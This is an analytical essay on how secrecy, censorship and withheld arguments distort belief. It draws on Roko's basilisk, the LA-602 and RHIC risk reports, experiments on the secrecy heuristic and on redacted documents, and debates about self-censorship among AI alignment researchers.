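The commenter did not go this far, and wanted Yudkowsky to refute the idea openly. The last step doesn't follow, because how a belief arose doesn't show that it is false. A child's only reason for believing that the garden mushrooms are poisonous may be that her father refuses to talk about them, but they could still be poisonous. Learning where her belief came from gives her a reason to look for better evidence, but no reason to eat the mushrooms. The basilisk can be judged on better evidence. The usual objection is that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, and that objection would be just as strong if nobody had banned Roko's post.

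The earlier steps can fail too. When a moderator is reliable, a ban is evidence about the banned idea, so people who respond to it are responding partly to the truth. Yudkowsky's ban on the basilisk also did not make everyone take it more seriously. One LessWrong user had already thought of a similar idea and had assumed that nobody on the site would fall for it. Learning of the ban significantly lowered this user's respect for Yudkowsky.

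Debunking is especially tempting when someone claims to have evidence but won't produce it. In a LessWrong thread where people posted beliefs they expected others to find irrational, one user gave a 2 per cent probability that Yudkowsky could kill people by getting them to read a short email. The user withheld some of the evidence to avoid helping anyone build such a weapon. When a critic asked for three examples, the user's answer included hypnotism and the affair of Roko's post. The critic granted that real secret evidence would justify the user's greater confidence, but thought it much more likely that the user was covering up for an embarrassing claim.

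That may well have been the right explanation of the user's hints, but it was irrelevant to whether such an email was possible. Another participant raised objections that anyone could consider without seeing the secret evidence. The user had written as if the weapon would work on anybody, but also seemed to think that each message would need tailoring to its victim. Such precise tailoring would take an exceptional ability to predict people, and someone with that ability could also influence elections or steer the work of other AI researchers. The participant asked how the world would look different if Yudkowsky had this power. The user conceded every point and abandoned the estimate.

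### Distrusting groups that hide their reasons

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected a secret organisation, all else equal, to reason worse than an open one and to be more prone to corruption. The argument behind this can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Outsiders cannot criticise reasons that a group hides from them.
2. A group that receives less criticism notices fewer of its own errors.
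3. Therefore, outsiders cannot rely on a group that hides its reasons to notice its errors.

An American physicist applied similar reasoning to national security in 1989. He argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, so open societies will develop better technology than their secretive rivals.

A group's decision to hide something can itself be one of the errors. A participant in *How anticipatory cover ups go wrong* thought that hiding unwelcome statistics makes sense only to people who believe the statistics will stay hidden and that hiding them will do less damage than releasing them. A secretive group has to judge both questions without critics who might point out its mistakes.

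But "all else equal" is an important qualification. One person unconvinced by the case against secrecy compared it with the case against psychiatric detention. Nearly everyone values personal freedom and can imagine detention going terribly wrong, but this doesn't settle how much detention there should be. To show that a secretive group is unreliable, its critics need to compare it with the same group working in public, where it would get more criticism but might also have more reason to hide its doubts. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that working in public can make scientists less honest.

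### The 2008 dispute about physics risks

On 19 June 2008, Yudkowsky published a comparison of two reports on whether a scientific project might destroy the world. LA-602, a classified report from the 1940s by Edward Teller and colleagues, examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The other was a public review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, reposted a summary of Yudkowsky's view that LA-602 seriously discussed the risks and the RHIC review was public relations.

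Brookhaven was under pressure to reassure people. According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, the laboratory received emails, calls and letters from as far away as India and Australia after a story in the *Sunday Times*. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, issued a press release saying that responsible scientists had concluded there was "no chance" of a disaster. The journalist who wrote the story thought the outcry was entirely Brookhaven's own fault.

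Yudkowsky thought scientists could no longer admit to any uncertain danger without risking their funding, whereas LA-602 could end with an acknowledgment that some possibility remained. He concluded that an honest assessment of such a risk would require a classified project and a report written only for scientists and withheld from the public for fifty years. In support, one commenter cited Frank Wilczek, a physicist on the RHIC review committee whose letter had started the discussion of strangelets. According to a passage the commenter quoted, Wilczek had to serve "to pay the wages of his sin". The commenter concluded that a scientist who admits a risk will be punished for it.

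Other commenters disputed that secrecy explained the difference. Teller's group could safely mention remaining doubts because a military project would get its money anyway, while the RHIC reviewers had no such assurance. Yudkowsky compared only two reports, written half a century apart for different sponsors, so his comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of secure funding. One participant thought that scientists could produce a good report in public if they had no reason to fear the consequences.

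One critic also objected on political grounds that taxpayers would have to fund research that might kill them without learning what the risks were. If they could be persuaded to accept that, the critic argued, it would be easier to persuade them to accept risks they knew about, as they already accept deaths on the roads. A supporter of Yudkowsky's proposal replied that people know how to keep secrets but not how to cure the public of its biases.

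Secrecy would not reduce self-interest either. The same critic mentioned mechanics and dentists, who are often paid both to say what needs fixing and to fix it. Another commenter noted that Teller's group had not been committed to going ahead with the bomb tests, while particle physicists had worked for years to get their accelerators approved and built. The physicists would have the same stake in their report's conclusion even if nobody outside could read it.

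Publishing the collider assessments at least opened them to criticism. A physicist later argued that the limits they placed on the risk were not small, given the scale of the possible catastrophe. Outsiders could not examine LA-602 in this way while it was classified.

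## Do people misjudge an idea because it is secret?

In the few experiments on this question, people rated a document more highly when researchers told them it had once been secret. The effect was modest, and the readers were not necessarily making a mistake. Research on censorship deals with a different situation, in which people know or suspect that something exists but can't read it. The results there depend heavily on whether people notice that something is missing and care about it.

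### The secrecy heuristic

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Department's paper favoured intervening and the National Security Council's paper opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the State Department's paper had been classified, and told others that the Council's had been. Most people thought that whichever paper was labelled classified was more accurate and better reasoned. If one paper had simply been better written,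 both groups would have preferred it.

In the third experiment, all participants read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some believed it had been secret until recently, and others believed it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the National Security Council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

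Melonie Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that secret information received an average quality rating of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.93 for public information. The difference of 0.53 is about 5 per cent of the scale's range. If the ratings had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of two points, the effect would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small. An effect of that size could tip a close decision, but it would hardly persuade anyone of something they found absurd.

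Travers and his co-authors offered three reasons why people might judge this way. Secret information is sometimes better, as when a share tip is worth money only while few people know it. People also learn from gossip that secrets tend to be interesting. And governments employ large agencies to collect and protect secret information, as if it were valuable. People may apply a rule of thumb that works in these cases to cases where it doesn't. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) mentions a possible example from the WikiLeaks disclosures of American government documents. People who normally distrusted American officials believed what the same officials had written in private.

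Direct replications are scarce. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (2025), Kelly, Budescu and colleagues had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate the quality of information. They varied the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information, but not whether it was secret. The original experiments also covered a narrow range of subjects. According to someone who had read the paper, the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics because participants would already have opinions about familiar ones. The results therefore apply best to readers who have little other information to judge by, whereas an expert on arms sales might ignore a secrecy label.

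### Is it a mistake to trust a secret more?

In the *New York Times* article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers concluded that people overvalue information just because it is secret. The experiments don't quite establish this. Several readers who commented on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) said that they would also trust the secret document more, and gave sensible reasons. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read the document, whereas a press office has usually helped with a document meant for publication. The author of a classified paper can use every public source and some secret ones. One reader compared the two documents to jewels in a locked box and an unlocked one, where someone who can't value jewels will reasonably guess that the locked box holds the better one.

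Most participants probably knew nothing about Belarusian jets, so they had reason to use any clue they could find, including whether a paper was classified. The experiments didn't measure how much more accurate classified papers are than public ones, so they can't show whether participants relied too much on classification.

The ratings of reasoning are harder to defend. A reader can't tell from a memo whether its facts are right, but he can judge its argument for himself. If the same argument seems better to him once he hears that it was secret, the label has changed his opinion of the reasoning. He might be giving the writers credit for knowledge they left out, which would be reasonable up to a point.

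A 2021 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, says that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. This is a professional judgement, not a measurement, but it does concern accuracy, which the experiments did not test. Agencies could also favour their own secrets for reasons other than their secrecy, such as having paid a great deal to get them.

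### Approving of secrecy is different

The researchers thought their findings might help explain why most Americans in a poll accepted the National Security Agency's tracking of phone records. People might assume that a secret programme collects valuable information without asking what the information is. But this explanation goes beyond what the experiments tested. Someone can believe a spy's report and still object to a secret war based on it.

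Rachel Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) tested approval directly in three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Each respondent read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that might spread. The US government told the public about its operation in one crisis and kept its operation completely secret in the other. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded. In the third experiment, they also read that military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome.

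| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2 | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3 (secrecy gave no advantage) | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

People disliked secrecy, but they cared much more about success. Myrick worried that respondents might have given the outcome too much weight because they learned it separately. She repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who read everything before giving a single rating, and secrecy mattered even less to them.

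The drop between the first two columns may mean that part of the initial disapproval was a guess that secret operations turn out badly, which no longer mattered once people knew the outcome. If so, these respondents were not treating secrecy as a sign of quality. This doesn't contradict the secrecy heuristic, since they were judging an operation and not a document, but it shows that generalising from one to the other is risky.

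The reason for secrecy also affects how people react. In an experiment reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more tolerant if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made agreement more likely, and less tolerant if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that partial secrecy may even increase support for a military action, because people infer that the action is succeeding when unnamed officials reveal some details of it.

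### What people make of a blacked-out page

In these experiments, people eventually got to read the secret documents. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) instead studied what happens when readers can see that something is missing. They used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but a popular conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government covered it up.

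The researchers recruited 2,524 people online in 2014 and gave all of them a short, balanced account of the two explanations. One group then read three government documents supporting the official explanation. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so both groups could read the same words. A control group read old recipes instead.

Everyone then rated several statements about the crash, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 6, where a higher score meant more belief in the conspiracy. The average score was 2.32 for people who read the clean documents and 2.52 for people who saw black boxes, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Eighteen per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second leaned towards the conspiracy theory, meaning they scored above the midpoint of the scale.

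Among the people who read recipes, the figure was 26 per cent. The unredacted documents had therefore persuaded some readers that the official explanation was right, and the redactions undid most of that effect. People who read the redacted documents were no more inclined to believe in a conspiracy than people who read none of the documents. This evidence suggests that a government that has to black out part of a file would do no better by withholding all of it.

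The boxes changed people's opinion of the government's honesty, and also made readers think it more likely that a missile had brought down the plane and less likely that a mechanical failure had. Nyhan and colleagues think readers inferred that the government must have something to hide. The researchers expected this effect to be stronger in people already inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but it wasn't.

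In a second study, the researchers told readers that the government had removed text to protect aviation safety and national security. People who saw black boxes still believed in the conspiracy more than people who saw clean documents. This time, though, even the documents with boxes reduced belief compared with the control group.

These results fit well with the secrecy heuristic. In both cases, people seem to assume that what the government hides is more revealing than what it publishes, so they trust a secret document once they can read it and distrust a public one when they see that part of it is missing.

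### Does a ban make people want or believe a message?

Older research deals with messages that people don't get to hear. According to the psychological theory of reactance, people who lose a freedom want it back and place more value on whatever it gave them. Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold tested this in *The Effects of Censorship and Attractiveness of the Censor on Attitude Change* (1973). They told students who were expecting to hear a speech that it had been censored. The students then wanted to hear it more, and their opinions moved towards the position it would have defended.

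The change of opinion is striking because the speaker had not yet had a chance to persuade anybody. But students who never hear a speech can't find out that it is bad. Someone who tracks down a banned argument may find it unconvincing, as several people did with Roko's basilisk. An effect that researchers measure soon after a ban might therefore disappear once people hear the message.

Outside the laboratory, a ban can send people looking for ways round it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied one such ban in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Millions of people in China responded by getting virtual private networks (VPNs), software that can bypass such blocks. Many who got a VPN to keep looking at photographs then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier.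 Some who had shown no interest in politics began to read banned political pages on Wikipedia and to follow Chinese activists.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang got a very different result in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. About half the students did not use it, and almost none of those who did spent time reading blocked foreign news. Access alone therefore had little effect on what the students knew or believed. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read the foreign news, partly by rewarding them for answering questions about it. Those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their opinions changed considerably.

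The two studies are easy to reconcile. Instagram's users lost something they knew and enjoyed every day. The students in Beijing had grown up without foreign news and didn't miss it. Censorship still affected their opinions, since they changed their minds when they did read the news, but it didn't make them curious.

### The Streisand effect and the bans that work

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over an aerial picture of her Malibu house in an online archive of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after the lawsuit became news, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

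Streisand's lawsuit almost certainly drew attention to the photograph she wanted removed. But if her lawyers had persuaded the photographer to remove it with a polite phone call, nobody would have named an effect after her. People who judge suppression by its famous failures make an error called survivorship bias, because they consider only the cases that attracted attention and miss the successful ones that didn't.

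The error can be large. Suppose moderators on various forums delete 1,000 posts and 20 of the deletions backfire, a rate of 2 per cent. The public hears about all 20, but only 5 of the 980 that worked. Someone who collects the known cases will find that 20 of the 25 backfired, and conclude that deletion backfires 80 per cent of the time. Collecting more cases in the same way won't correct the estimate.

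Nyhan and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding at random who would see black boxes. To study real deletions, a researcher could choose random entries from a forum's moderation log and count how many people went looking for each post afterwards. The researcher would also need to look at similar posts that the moderators left alone, because some of the deleted posts would have attracted attention anyway. Hobbs and Roberts could follow what people did after the Instagram block, but they studied a sudden ban on a very popular service, which is among the kinds most likely to provoke a reaction.

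### Why researchers might keep too much to themselves

People who hold information can misjudge secrecy too. In an online debate about alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), one writer argued that researchers are too afraid of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. This fear can lead them to keep useful work private. The writer suggested that the fear comes partly from **loss aversion**, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

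For example, suppose a researcher thinks that publishing a result has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 6 units of harm. The expected benefit is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2,

so she should publish. If she counts harm double, the calculation becomes

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1,

and she keeps the result to herself. A whole field of people who reasoned like this would withhold a good deal of work that was worth publishing.

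The writer's other main suggestion was **status quo bias**, a preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher feels responsible if she publishes something harmful, but if she stays silent, she probably never learns what good publishing would have done. The writer added that fear makes people more skeptical of vague benefits than of vague harms. They doubt that a worried researcher who joins an AI company will make others take the risk seriously, but readily believe that a single paper will bring dangerous AI closer, even though both predictions are uncertain for much the same reasons.

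These explanations are plausible, but people may also have good reasons for the same behaviour. Publication is irreversible, so it may be right to give harm some extra weight. A critic in the same debate pointed out that many people follow a moral rule of doing no harm, which is different from miscalculating. He also thought that waiting often does little harm, because someone else will probably publish an important and correct idea eventually, and he can then discuss it freely. He decided case by case, found this stressful and expected never to know whether he had been right.

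Nobody appears to have measured loss aversion or status quo bias in alignment researchers' decisions to publish. Most research on loss aversion is about people's own money and possessions, and it may not apply in the same way to benefits and harms for humanity. Status quo bias would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could all read about the same imaginary finding. Half would be told that it will be published next week unless they object, and the other half that it will stay private unless they release it. If the second group kept it private much more often, the default would be influencing their decisions. The test would not show which group made the better choice.

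The nearest evidence comes from studies of personal secrets. Kardas, Kumar and Epley (2017), in *Exaggerating the Reputational Costs of Revealing Secrets*, reported three experiments suggesting that people overestimate how harshly others will judge them for a confession. In one, participants lied during a discussion and concealed it, then expected others to judge them more harshly for admitting the lie than those others actually did. Alignment researchers may similarly overestimate how much their colleagues would blame them for publishing. That would be a reason to worry less about their reputations, but it has no bearing on whether publishing a finding is dangerous.

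### Would a forum ban have the same effects?

None of these studies tested a forum's ban on an argument about AI. The suspicion that Nyhan and colleagues found seems the most likely effect to carry over, because it requires only that readers notice a gap and wonder what was there, as readers of LessWrong's December 2010 thread certainly did. However, the government in the experiment was accused of shooting down an airliner, so hiding text made it look guilty. A moderator who deletes someone else's post has no such crime to hide, although readers may suspect that he wants to protect his organisation from embarrassment. The research on secret negotiations suggests that they would resent that motive more than a wish to protect people.

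It is much less clear that the secrecy heuristic would apply to deleted posts. Readers can infer from a "classified" label that officials thought a document worth protecting, and the study participants could then read the document. Most people who hear about a deleted post can't read it, and the moderator may have called it worthless. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. The heuristic is more relevant to an AI company that tells the public about alarming results it can't release, since people may trust those results more than if the company had published them in a paper.

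Curiosity probably depends on the audience. Regular users of LessWrong were used to discussing whatever they liked, so they resembled the Instagram users more than the students in Beijing. People who had never visited the site had no reason to miss one post until journalists told them about it.

An average can also obscure the reactions that matter most to a moderator. A ban might leave nearly everyone's opinion of an argument unchanged but badly frighten one reader in a thousand, as the ban on Roko's post apparently frightened the man who had not taken it seriously before. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily include no such reader.

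A better test would use a harmless but unfamiliar argument about AI. Some participants would read that a moderator had removed it as dangerous, others that a moderator had removed it as off-topic, and the rest would read nothing about a removal. Everyone would rate how plausible they expected the argument to be, then read it and rate it again. Comparing the two ratings would separate a ban's effect on people who never see the argument from any effect that remains after they read it.

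## How does withholding arguments distort what a group concludes?

In the experiments on secrecy, people knew or suspected that someone had hidden something. A lopsided record can also mislead readers who suspect nothing, like the tenant whose landlord showed him only the favourable letters. LessWrong's page *Filtered Evidence* warns that evidence selected in this way can be highly misleading, but adds that it is still useful to people who handle it with care.

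### Why the selection matters

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer should take this into account. But if boxes carry enough such signs, a salesman who mentions only the favourable ones could apparently make a buyer believe anything.

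The way out is to treat the salesman's choice of what to say as part of the evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails. Whichever side it favours comes up two times in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different results:

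| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so they rise to 8 to 1. Under the last rule, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they end at 1 to 16. Under the middle rule, the listener learns only that at least three flips were heads. That would happen 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 per cent of the time with one that favours tails, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favours heads.

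The point at which a speaker stops is evidence too. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky says the buyer's belief should start at 50 per cent and rise with every point the salesman makes, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. When the salesman says "Therefore" and stops, it should drop sharply, because the buyer now knows that there are no more points. Another commenter imagined that lightning kills the salesman just after he has announced which box he will argue for. The buyer should then stay at about 50 per cent, because the silence has nothing to do with the contents of the box. Likewise, when a moderator closes a discussion, readers can no longer infer that a side fell silent because it had run out of arguments.

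### An example with ten arguments

Suppose there are ten arguments about whether something is dangerous, five for and five against. Each argument for multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and hears all ten will end at 50 per cent.

Now suppose people withhold three of the arguments against. A reader who doesn't know this sees five arguments for the danger and two against, and calculates the odds as

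1.5⁵ / 1.5² = 1.5³ = 3.375,

or about 3.4 to 1. That is a probability of 77 per cent. He has made no mistake in weighing what he read. Asking more people wouldn't help either, since a hundred readers of the same seven arguments would all arrive at 77 per cent, and their agreement would make the figure look more trustworthy.

A second reader knows that ten arguments exist and that people withhold only arguments against the danger. She can infer that the three missing arguments are all against the danger, so she divides the odds by 1.5³ and returns to 50 per cent without having heard them.

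If people instead withhold three arguments for the danger, the first reader's odds fall to 1 to 3.375, a probability of 23 per cent. Withholding three arguments can therefore move an estimate 27 points in either direction. Anyone who claims that secrecy makes people overrate or underrate a danger needs to know which arguments are missing.

Few readers know, as the second reader does, both how many arguments are missing and which side they support. If she thought that only one argument against the danger was missing, her estimate would be too high, at 69 per cent, and if she thought five were missing, it would be too low, at 31 per cent. Knowing which side the missing arguments support matters even more. Suppose she learns that three arguments are missing but thinks it equally likely that all three are for the danger or all three against. Her estimate should be 92 per cent in the first case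 and 50 per cent in the second, which averages to 71 per cent, close to the estimate of the reader who suspected nothing.

The example also gives every argument equal strength, but people who want to win a debate have the most reason to suppress the other side's strongest arguments. If the three missing arguments each favoured safety by 3 to 1, someone who heard everything would put the danger at 11 per cent, and the careful reader's corrected estimate of 50 per cent would still be much too high. The arguments must also be independent, like the reports of fear about Roko's post.

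### How suspicious should a reader be?

A reader who accounts for how arguments were selected can reasonably respond to a weak argument for a claim by believing the claim less. If a defence lawyer's entire case is that his client is kind to animals, the jury may well become more confident of the client's guilt, because the lawyer would have presented an alibi if there were one. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern's website, models this statistically by treating each argument as a number drawn at random around an average that the reader is trying to estimate. A number below the current estimate normally lowers it, but can raise it once the reader accounts for the numbers that somebody has censored.

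People can abuse that reasoning by calling any unwelcome argument "filtered" and ignoring it. Yudkowsky thinks this is usually unjustified. Someone who is annoyed by an argument probably already knows the subject, including the strongest points on his own side, so he has no reason to think others are missing. The blue stamp is still evidence. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from one side only, does need to be careful.

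In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that many false claims are hard to defend convincingly, so even a paid advocate who makes a convincing case provides weak evidence that his claim is true. If convincing arguments for false claims were easy to find, the listener's standards would be at fault.

Courts deal with selective presentation by giving each side an advocate, so that someone has a motive to present every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious investigator when only two answers are possible, but he is less hopeful about questions with many sides. AI risk has many sides, so a debate between someone who expects dangerous AI soon and someone who expects harmless AI much later may never mention the possibility that dangerous AI will come late.

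### Which arguments about AI go missing?

Researchers who fear speeding up dangerous AI may keep promising techniques private. These techniques are reasons to expect advanced AI soon, so readers who never hear of them will expect it later than they should.

Fear of disapproval can keep people on either side from sharing their arguments. On a forum where most people are worried about AI, a doubter may withhold an objection to avoid looking ignorant or callous, and readers will then overrate the danger. In a university department where most people consider the subject silly, the worried people have more reason to keep quiet. In LessWrong's 2010 thread, supporters of the ban may have stayed out for fear of spreading the idea rather than fear of disapproval.

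Nobody has counted the withheld arguments about AI, so there is no basis for assuming that those missing from each side cancel out. They might. In the example with ten arguments, withholding three on each side leaves two against two, and the reader gets the right answer by luck.

A LessWrong essay argues against self-censorship about AI capabilities (what AI systems can do, and the techniques that let them do more). Without at first naming it, the essay describes LessWrong as a strange place where people avoid saying anything "Risky", meaning anything that might advance AI capabilities, even if it is true and unlikely to offend. In this account, no government forbids Risky remarks, but people rebuke one another for them and warn researchers off projects that might have Risky results.

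The author accepted that some secrets are worth keeping and would not publish the design of a powerful AI, but complained that secrecy harms everyone else's thinking. Somebody who avoids a Risky idea has to reason around it or abandon the thought, and because everything is connected, errors creep into discussions of other subjects. According to the essay, people were even declining to mention published papers they thought important, or to say what they thought a human-level AI would need, because they didn't want to draw attention to them. The case for silence is probably weakest for published papers, since AI companies employ people to read them.

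The essay proposed several ways to recover some of the lost evidence:

- Researchers could carry out projects without publishing them, and tell only people they trust.
- More groups could share such work internally, as the author believed MIRI already did. People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI might form one.
- Outsiders could email their ideas to these groups, with a working demonstration to deter cranks.
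- LessWrong could let authors restrict a post to logged-in users, or to users with enough karma.

These measures would help the insiders, who would see more of the arguments. Everyone else would still see the filtered selection and have to take the insiders' conclusions on trust. A group could reduce the damage by announcing roughly how many arguments it was withholding and which way they pointed. The second reader used this information to get back to 50 per cent. But a group that is mistaken, or wants to exaggerate, can make the same announcement.

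One reply complained that the essay's title was misleading because the essay was about whether LessWrong should host discussion of AI capabilities, not about self-censorship in general. The complaint is reasonable, since a person can oppose fear of unpopular opinions and still think a public forum is the wrong place for advice on building more powerful AI.

Another LessWrong post argued the opposite, that people should stop publishing ideas and research about AI. Its author said that every small delay helps, even if other people post harmful research daily. The post recommended writing only things that help people reason better or that persuade researchers that their plans for controlling AI will fail. If everyone followed this advice, readers would see the arguments that such plans will fail but not the technical work that might show that one of them succeeds. They would become too pessimistic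 about those plans, even if there were good reasons for the policy.

### Is it enough to warn readers?

People might not need to publish every argument if knowing that some are withheld can correct the distortion. In a LessWrong debate about public honesty, one participant said that most of the harm comes from people who treat a filtered discussion as if it were complete. He thought it would be better to teach them that public debate is missing some arguments than to try to include them all.

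His opponent answered that private thinking depends heavily on public information. When friends meet to decide what to support, they mostly use facts and arguments from public sources, so a filter on public debate distorts private decisions as well. The opponent also argued that a group sometimes needs common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In the example with ten arguments, every member of a committee might privately correct the odds to 50 per cent but assume that the others still believe 77. Each would then hesitate to propose a change that all of them would support. The first participant replied that people could try to create common knowledge where they need it, and that ordinary knowledge is enough most of the time.

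His own example of a useful silence was about AI. He believed that if advanced AI is coming, efforts to stop global warming will achieve much less than people think. He was willing never to say so, because many people who care about the climate would respond by rejecting the idea that advanced AI is coming, and he cared more about their being right about AI. His opponent called this marketing, because a soft-drink company could use the same strategy on customers loyal to a rival brand, and it would work equally well whether or not the claim was true. A third person, who defended such silences in some cases, thought that withholding an argument because people will react to it irrationally is very different from withholding it because it would rightly change their minds.

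That distinction is sound, but whoever decides to keep quiet also decides which reactions count as irrational. Someone with a stake in the outcome can easily classify a good objection as irrational.

### Should people withhold a truth because of its effects?

Jessica Taylor's *dialogue on appeals to consequences*, which started an argument on LessWrong in 2019, is about the same disagreement. Two characters, Carter and Quinn, discuss a charity called People Against Drowning Puppies. It spent $1.2 million last year and claims to have saved 2,170 puppies, at $553 each. Carter has talked to former employees and calculates that it saved 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn objects that Carter shouldn't say so because it will have bad consequences.

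The blogger Jeff Kaufman replied in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) that Taylor was using her title phrase more broadly than usual. An appeal to consequences is normally the fallacy of inferring that a claim is false because it would be bad if it were true. For example, it would be terrible if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, but that isn't evidence that it will miss. Quinn argues that Carter should avoid saying something because *saying* it would do harm. This may be bad advice, but it isn't a confusion about what is true.

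One commenter on the dialogue also objected that the example was unfair to Quinn's side. Exposing the charity clearly has good consequences, because a culture in which people check whether charities work is worth far more than one charity's income. So a reader who sympathises with Carter may only be noticing that Quinn has misjudged the consequences. To test whether consequences should count at all, the example would need to be one where telling the truth does more harm than good.

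Another commenter offered a hypothetical case in which a researcher's study finds that a vaccine causes autism (real studies have found no such link). Publishing the result might lead parents to refuse vaccines that save lives. A defender of the dialogue answered that the researcher should reconsider his belief that vaccines are safe before working out what publication would do. Other researchers might have found the same thing and hidden it, in which case the literature would be reassuring because of the same caution he was about to exercise.

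A policy of silence can support itself. If five researchers each get a result that contradicts the literature, and each compares it with a literature that omits the other four, each will conclude that his own is a fluke and leave it out. Still, a single study that contradicts hundreds of others is usually wrong, even after some allowance for hidden results, so a researcher with such a result need not publish it straight away. He could first ask colleagues privately whether they had seen anything similar.

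The participants also disagreed about procedure. One suggested that people could pause to settle whether saying something is a good idea, then return to the original subject. The dialogue's defender thought this would make silencing people far too easy, since anyone could derail a discussion by raising the question. The defender did not claim that people must always tell everybody everything, and was happy for them to discuss at another time whether saying something was wise.

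### Joshi's damaged commons

In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi calls the evidence and ideas a community shares its "epistemic commons". Most people don't know how a zipper works, for example, but they can look it up because somebody else does. Joshi thinks social pressure can ruin this shared resource in the way overfishing can ruin a fishery, even though each boat takes only a little. Each person holds back a little evidence to avoid trouble, and the losses add up.

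His main example concerns three engineers who look after a popular dam. All three know that its materials are good and its structure is sound. One also knows that rainfall upstream has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. Together, these facts show that the dam will break. But each engineer knows only one of the worrying facts, which isn't enough to outweigh the two reassuring ones, so each reasonably believes that the dam will hold. Raising a concern would annoy people and, as far as each can tell, achieve nothing.

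As in the earlier example, suppose each fact favours its side by 3 to 2 and the odds start even. Each engineer knows two facts that suggest the dam will hold and one that suggests it won't, and so gives it a 60 per cent chance of holding. If they shared all five facts, they would have two for and three against, and the chance would be 40 per cent. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly, and nobody needs to be selfish, as Joshi supposes that the engineers' own houses stand in the path of the water.

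Joshi applies the idea to political parties, where Alice might disagree with her party about crime, Bob about the minimum wage and Claire about abortion. Each trusts the party on everything else, so each keeps quiet to avoid helping the other side. An organisation working on AI risk could have the same problem. One employee might doubt that advanced AI will arrive soon, another that it will seek power and a third that nobody will be able to stop it. If each accepts the two steps they haven't studied, all three may keep endorsing an argument that they would reject if they shared their doubts.

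He concludes that people have a duty to speak up against social pressure, at least sometimes and when doing so wouldn't harm them too much. People who never speak up benefit from others' candour without contributing any. Even one dissenter can make a big difference by showing other doubters that they aren't alone. He doesn't admire people who disagree for the sake of it. Most groups are right about most things, so a habitual contrarian will usually be wrong, and listeners learn little from an objection the contrarian would have made anyway.

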